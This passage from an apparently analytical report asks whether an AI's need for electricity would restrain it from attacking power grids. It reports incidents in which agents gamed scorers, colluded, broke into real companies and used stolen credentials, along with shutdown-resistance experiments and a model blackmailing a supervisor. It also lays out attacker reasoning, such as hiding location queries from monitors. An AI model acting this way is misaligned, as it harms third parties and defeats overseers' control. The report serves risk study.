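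### Does mutual dependence prevent attacks?

People and the AI both need the grid, and each may come to need the other to run it. This mutual dependence may not prevent a conflict between them. Political scientists have studied for decades whether countries that depend on each other for trade are less likely to fight, and their findings are mixed.

Keohane and Nye (2012) argue in *Power and interdependence*, first published in 1977, that influence comes from unequal dependence. The side that would lose less if the relationship changed can threaten to change it. They distinguish sensitivity, which is how quickly and badly a change hurts before anyone adjusts, from vulnerability, which is how much it still hurts afterwards. In the early 1970s, large Soviet grain purchases pushed up American food prices, so the United States was sensitive to the trade. But it was less vulnerable than the Soviet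 Union. If the trade had stopped, the United States could have stored its grain or given it away as aid, while the Soviet Union would have had to slaughter livestock and eat less meat.

Applied to people and AI systems, the distinction gives roughly this picture today:

| What is lost | Sensitivity | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| People lose AI's help in running the grid | slight, with worse forecasts and busier operators | low, as long as operators can do the work themselves |
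| People lose the public grid | severe within hours | very high |
| The AI loses the public grid | severe, and immediate at campuses without backup | high, unless it has its own power or copies elsewhere |
| The AI loses human labor | slight at first at sites with their own power | very high until robots can do repairs |

By this reasoning, people are in the stronger position for now because they could run the grid without AI, as they did for more than a century. They would lose some of that advantage if utilities stopped training people to do what the software does.

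The less dependent side doesn't always win. Keohane and Nye point out that the more dependent side may be more willing to suffer, as North Vietnam was when the United States tried to coerce it. Exploiting dependence can also provoke violence. In 1940 and 1941 the United States embargoed Japan, which depended heavily on imports, and Japan responded by attacking Pearl Harbor and the Philippines. People who tried to control an AI by rationing its electricity would take a similar risk.

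*Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (2009) argues that the less economically dependent side can turn its advantage into political influence only if trading economic benefits for political concessions leaves both sides better off than bargaining over the economic benefits alone. Suppose people offered an AI more electricity in return for full access to its reasoning. An honest AI might accept, but an AI whose plans depended on secrecy would refuse any amount of electricity, because the inspection would reveal those plans.

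Writers on cyberwar use the term "entanglement" for the kind of restraint this report is about. An attacker is entangled with its victim if a successful attack would also seriously harm the attacker. The usual example is a Chinese cyberattack on the American power grid, which would damage an economy that China trades with heavily. North Korea trades much less with the rest of the world, so it would have less to lose.

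One large advantage of entanglement over the threat of punishment is that it can deter an attacker even if nobody could identify them. An AI that blacked out its own data center would lose electricity whether or not investigators discovered who did it. Governments sometimes hold back from hurting a rival because they would hurt themselves too. In 2009 the Chinese army urged its government to sell some of the country's dollar holdings to punish the United States for arming Taiwan. China's central bank replied that China would also lose a lot of money, and the government sided with the bank.

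An AI that depends on the power grid could still attack it if it underestimated how long the blackout would last. Countries that traded heavily with each other went to war in 1914, and most of their leaders expected the war to be short. An AI could similarly expect the power back in two days and cause an outage that lasted two months.

### The gas that crossed Ukraine

The closest recent case of enemies sharing energy infrastructure is Russia's use of Ukrainian pipelines during the war. Russia invaded in February 2022, but its gas kept flowing through Ukraine to Europe under a five-year contract until 1 January 2025 (Associated Press, 2025). The Russian state company Gazprom earned money from the sales, and Ukraine earned transit fees.

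Russia and Ukraine both held back. Euromaidan Press' *Russia avoided Ukraine’s gas targets for 3 years* reports that Russia mostly avoided hitting the gas transport system over those three years. Ukrainian soldiers captured Sudzha, a Russian town on the pipeline's route to the border. In December 2024 they still held the town and the gas was still flowing, according to Gas Processing News' *Russian gas flows via Ukraine for last days as transit deal crumbles* (2024).

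After the contract ended, Russia attacked Ukraine's gas system much more often. S&P Global's *Ukraine’s Naftogaz faced 229 Russian attacks in 2025* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian state gas company counted 229 attacks that year and 172 in the previous three years combined, a rise from about 5 a month to 19. In August 2025, drones struck a compressor station near the Romanian border. The station was on a route that brought in liquefied gas from Greek terminals, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Energy's *russia Attacked a Gas Transmission System Facility that Provides a Diversified Route* (2025). Mitrova, an energy analyst, told S&P Global that the gas system was an obvious target "now that Moscow no longer needs to preserve transit flows to Europe".

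Dependence on the pipeline seems to have restrained Russia until the gas stopped, but the evidence is weaker than the totals alone make it look. S&P Global also reports that Russia had repeatedly attacked gas storage sites and other gas facilities since February 2022, while it still needed the pipeline. The largest increase came six months or more after the gas stopped, with 158 of the 229 attacks in 2025 falling in the second half of the year. Russia was also building far more drones by then, and in March it had agreed to a 30-day pause in strikes on energy facilities, which it didn't fully observe.

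Even on the most favorable reading, the restraint protected only a pipeline. From the first winter of the war, Russia bombed the power stations and substations that served the Ukrainian public. An AI could likewise spare the lines that serve its data centers and attack anything else in a country, as far as the physics of the grid allowed.

The case also shows that dependence can shrink gradually. The German broadcaster DW reports that about 15 billion cubic meters of gas crossed Ukraine in 2023, down from about 65 billion in 2020, when the contract began. Most of Gazprom's customers in central Europe found other suppliers at a higher price. Slovakia's largest gas utility expected to pay about €90 million more a year, according to Energy Connects' *Russia and Ukraine End Five Decades of Gas Transit to Europe*. An AI that added private power plants one by one would reduce its dependence on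 the grid in much the same way, and people might not notice when it had enough plants to do without the grid.

Ukraine ended the arrangement by refusing to renew the contract. According to DW, this meant losing about $800 million a year in fees for Ukraine and nearly $5 billion in sales for Gazprom. But Ukraine's economy is about a tenth the size of Russia's, so Ukraine lost more relative to the size of its economy. It was fighting for its survival and accepted the loss. Keohane and Nye warn that this kind of commitment can outweigh dependence.

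An AI would be more restrained than Russia in some ways. Russia lost some income when the gas stopped, but the country carried on, whereas an AI without electricity stops altogether. It would therefore have far more reason to leave its supply alone. In other ways it would be less restrained, because it would lack the restraints that Russia and Ukraine had. They had a written contract, customers who wanted it to continue and long experience of dealing with each other, and each expected to need money the following year, whatever happened that week.

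### What restraint needs, and what an AI facing shutdown lacks

Deterrence works only if the attacker believes that attacking will leave it worse off than holding back. This requires a credible threat, a way to communicate it, and a future that the attacker wants to preserve.

People can easily make a credible threat to cut off an AI's power, since they run the power stations and control the fuel. But to deter the AI, they must also promise to keep the power on if it behaves. If they have decided to delete the AI whatever it does, the threat gives it no reason to behave. The threat might also fail to deter an AI that only suspects they have decided this.

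People can't bargain with an AI they haven't found, or with one that doesn't answer, like the agents in RAND's exercise. An AI with thousands of copies may not have one that can speak for the rest. If the copies have diverged, a deal with some of them might leave others free to attack. Entanglement relies less on communication, because the AI can work out for itself that it needs electricity.

The problem is harder to fix when an AI expects to lose its computers soon. If it expects to lose them tomorrow, causing a blackout today loses it only one day of running, so entanglement would stop restraining it just when people were most worried about an attack.

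An AI in that position might still avoid causing a blackout if it cared about something besides its own computers. It might have copies in another country that people would hunt harder after one, or it might expect a successor with similar goals to need the grid. It might also need people to have electricity so they could finish a project it cared about.

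## Might an AI damage the grid without weighing its own dependence?

An AI might well damage the grid without weighing its own dependence on it. It would hold back for its own sake only if it cared whether it kept running, knew where its electricity came from and could predict roughly how far a blackout would spread. In 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' computers while badly misunderstanding their own situation. None attacked a power grid, but an AI may become able to do serious damage before it has the foresight to avoid harming itself.

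### A meltdown instead of a war

One commenter on AI Impacts' essay, looking for the weakest system that could do great harm, proposed an outcome more like a nuclear meltdown than a nuclear war. The commenter imagined a successor to ChaosGPT, a 2023 experiment in which someone told an AI agent to destroy humanity. The successor plays the part of an evil AI without thinking through the consequences. It gains control of a large amount of computing, communications and power by hacking and deceiving people, with dire results for humanity. Later it needs maintenance and tries to call technicians, but nobody answers and the phone doesn't work. The AI eventually fails because it still relied on people.

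Another commenter objected that an AI able to kill everyone at once would have the foresight to secure its own supplies first. That seems right for an AI that capable, but the AI in the meltdown scenario is much weaker and has no real plan.

The meltdown scenario is plausible only if an AI can learn to cause damage before it understands what it depends on. An AI that could organise a national blackout could presumably also find out which grid supplies its own servers. A smaller attack takes much less planning but could still start an unpredictable cascade of failures. The scenario therefore best fits an AI that can cause a local failure but doesn't consider what could follow.

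### Good hackers with a poor grasp of their situation

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had this mixture of abilities. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack to a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. Perhaps 30 to 40% of these tasks were impossible by accident, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found one another on an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

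Their aims were narrow. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 were seeking access to the software that would score them, or information about it. Many were also looking for solutions to their tasks. METR had other AI agents classify these aims and didn't check the results closely, so the numbers are approximate.

The attack was also unnecessary. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate any flag without breaking into anything. They didn't submit these flags because they believed the scorer would read a record of their work and disqualify them. METR believes OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have gotten perfect scores by submitting the flags. Some agents also thought Hugging Face might be hosting the programs they were supposed to break into, and METR couldn't determine why.

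An AI that misjudges its test this badly could also misjudge its electricity supply. But METR didn't investigate whether the agents would have done more serious harm, and at least one showed some restraint. It had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's servers, and it decided not to do either because of the ethical risks. It still kept using stolen credentials, and METR found that ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did.

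### Mistaking the real world for an exercise

An agent that mistakes a real power station for a simulated one has no reason to worry about its own electricity when it attacks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes how this kind of mistake led Claude models to break into three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access and that their task was to find a hidden flag, but because of a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the tests, the machines were connected to the internet.

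The three models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and obtained passwords and several hundred rows of data. In all four runs it recognised that the company's systems were real, but it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package under a name that the fictional company's instructions mentioned. It first reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
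- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and that its normal safeguards, which were off for these tests, would have blocked the behavior. The company has an interest in that interpretation, but the details mostly support it. In both these incidents and the attack on Hugging Face, agents harmed real systems while pursuing narrow tasks, though none of the incidents involved a power grid.

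The Mythos 5 case also shows how damage can spread beyond the intended target. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that Mythos 5 didn't know existed, and the model then used credentials stolen from the company to get further into the company's systems. If one of the 15 had belonged to an electric utility, an agent trying to win a game might have interfered with the grid by accident. An agent that doesn't know it is attacking the electricity supply can't weigh its own dependence on it. A blackout would still have been unlikely, because a utility's control computers are usually separate from the machines that download new software.

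### Agents that will end anyway

AI Impacts assumes an AI with long-term goals, but many AI agents exist only for a single task. An agent with six hours of work left, in a data center with a day's supply of diesel for its generators, could black out the local grid and still finish its task. The blackout would instead disrupt whatever was due to run there next.

The agents on the message board knew that their runs would end. Their leading coordinator had some agents recruit others with little computing budget left, because these had less to lose from experiments that might end their runs. One agent agreed to try something that could permanently crash its machine. It never reported back, and others warned everyone not to repeat the test. Another agent still had a very large budget but thought the scorer would disqualify it whatever it did. It agreed to end its run for the group's benefit, reasoning,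 "Our own utility maybe already near zero."

These agents could weigh harm to themselves when it affected their tasks. One planned to tamper with the scoring process but dropped the idea minutes before submitting its work. It had estimated that tampering might have a 20% chance of spoiling its result and less than a 5% chance of helping. By the same reasoning, an agent might refuse to risk a blackout that could interrupt its work today but ignore one that would begin tomorrow.

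An agent that cares about thousands of others on the same grid has more reason to protect it than one that cares only about its own last six hours. But wanting to help the group was also part of why many agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If a group decided that a blackout was useful, members who expected to end soon might volunteer to cause it.

### Not knowing where the electricity comes from

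A model can't directly detect which building it is in. It could look up the network address of the machine it is using and infer the likely region, but not which substation supplies the site or how much diesel the backup generators have. The model also often runs in one place and carries out its commands in another, so the address might not belong to the machine running the model. The agents in July also ran commands on a hacked machine that another customer had rented from the cloud company Modal. An agent that blacked out one region might therefore shut down the machine that runs its commands but not the one that runs its model, or the reverse.

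A careful AI would research its own dependence on the grid before attacking. But it would first have to think to do so, and asking about its own location might alert the people monitoring it. An AI in a hurry might skip the research.

Weighing its dependence on a grid wouldn't restrain a copy of the AI that gets its electricity elsewhere. A copy in Ireland that helped to black out Virginia may have correctly concluded that it didn't depend on Virginia's grid. It would have reason to spare the copies in Virginia only if it cared about them or needed them.

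### Several AIs on one grid

When many AIs share a grid, each may gain from its own attack but share the damage with all the others. Suppose that 100 AIs can each cut power to a small area for some purpose of their own. Each cut is worth 1 to the AI that makes it, but has a 1% chance of starting a large blackout that costs every AI 50. An AI that considers only its own cut expects to gain 1 and lose 0.5, so it goes ahead. If all 100 do the same, the chance of a large blackout is

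$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

and each AI expects to lose about 32 in return for its gain of 1.

Copies of the same model might avoid this, because they tend to reason alike and each could expect the others to choose as it did. They could also agree on rules. On the July message board, agents posted messages such as HOLD and VETO to stop one another from damaging shared tools, and these often worked. But one agent noted that many others were violating a hold, and another announced a risky step and gave the rest only about 40 seconds to object.

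A few days before the attack, on July 4, heavy traffic from OpenAI's agents caused an outage of Artifactory, an internal store of software packages that they were also using to exchange messages. The outage led to a security investigation, and OpenAI says that it switched to a fresh copy of the store on July 6, which erased the agents' messages. METR doesn't suggest that any agent intended the outage. A software store is much smaller than a power grid, but the agents did bring down a system they needed, and they lost their means of communication as a result.

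The AIs on a grid may also depend on it to different degrees, and one of them may be enough to cause a large blackout even if most of the others do no damage. If ten AIs could each cause such a blackout, and each independently had a 95% chance of never doing so, there would be about a 60% chance that none of them ever did.

On the other hand, an AI might protect the grid for the sake of other AIs. Fortune (2026) reports University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew other models existed. The researchers suggest the models may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or may be copying human behavior. An AI with this aversion might spare a grid it didn't need if it knew other AIs were using the grid.

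### An AI that serves a state at war

If a state at war orders an AI to attack an enemy's grid, the AI's own need for electricity may not affect the decision. The state's main data centers would normally be at home, on a different grid, and the state could treat any copies of the AI on the enemy's machines as expendable. Fear of retaliation might still prevent the attack, but that restraint would come from the people giving the orders rather than from the AI.

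An AI that attacks on its government's orders isn't misaligned in the sense used here, because it is doing what its users intend. It could become misaligned if it kept attacking after they told it to stop, or chose targets they didn't want. Dubber and Lazar worry about states losing control of autonomous cyberweapons in this way. The weapon's designers would probably have removed any reluctance to attack power systems, because a reluctant weapon would be useless. They might also have built it to act without instructions when it loses communications, as it would in a blackout it had caused.

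### Do models try to keep running?

An AI would also need to want to keep running for its dependence on the grid to hold it back. In experiments, some models have acted to avoid being shut down, but it's not clear that they value their own survival.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the most comprehensive of these experiments, which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran on 13 leading models. They gave each model a series of math problems and told it partway through that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95% of runs. When the researchers instructed the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took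 priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

Thorstad gives four reasons not to conclude too much from this about catastrophic risks. The models weren't doing anything harmful, the study covered only one task, and most of the stubborn resistance came from Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team also eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. This worked even when the team said it would wipe the model and replace it with a better one. The models also complied every time if the request to shut down came after they had finished the problems.

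These results suggest that the models were mostly trying to finish their work. If so, they would have reason to protect their electricity only until the work was done. Other results are harder to explain this way. In another test Thorstad mentions, Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

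*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) tested 23 models for self-preservation in the advice they give. In 1,000 invented cases, a new AI system performed slightly better on average than the one in use. Each model advised on every case twice, once as the existing system and once as its proposed replacement. Thirteen models recommended, in more than 40% of cases, keeping the old system when in the first role and replacing it when in the second. The rate was 61% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

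Random answers would produce a rate of 25%, but they would produce the opposite reversal just as often, and Migliarini and colleagues found that reversal extremely rare. The models were therefore favoring whichever system they were supposed to be, though they may simply have been playing the role they were given. One model's rate fell from 70% to 38% when it did more reasoning before answering, which suggests that careless thinking was part of the cause. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which tests a small model by having it choose between KEEP and STOP, similarly warns that choosing KEEP doesn't demonstrate a motive for self-preservation.

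Thorstad also doubts that self-preservation follows from having goals. An AI may have several goals, and staying on could help with one but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. Such an AI would be easier to shut down, but it would have less reason to spare its electricity supply for its own sake. Its reason for leaving the grid alone would have to be that people need it, or that it had been instructed to.

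None of these experiments tests whether a model takes its own power supply into account. Researchers could test this on a simulated network by giving agents a task whose quickest solution cuts power to the machines running them. They would tell only half of the agents about this effect. If the informed agents chose that solution less often, knowledge of their dependence would be restraining them. The result would be hard to interpret if the agents guessed that the danger wasn't real, as several of the models in the shutdown experiments may have done.
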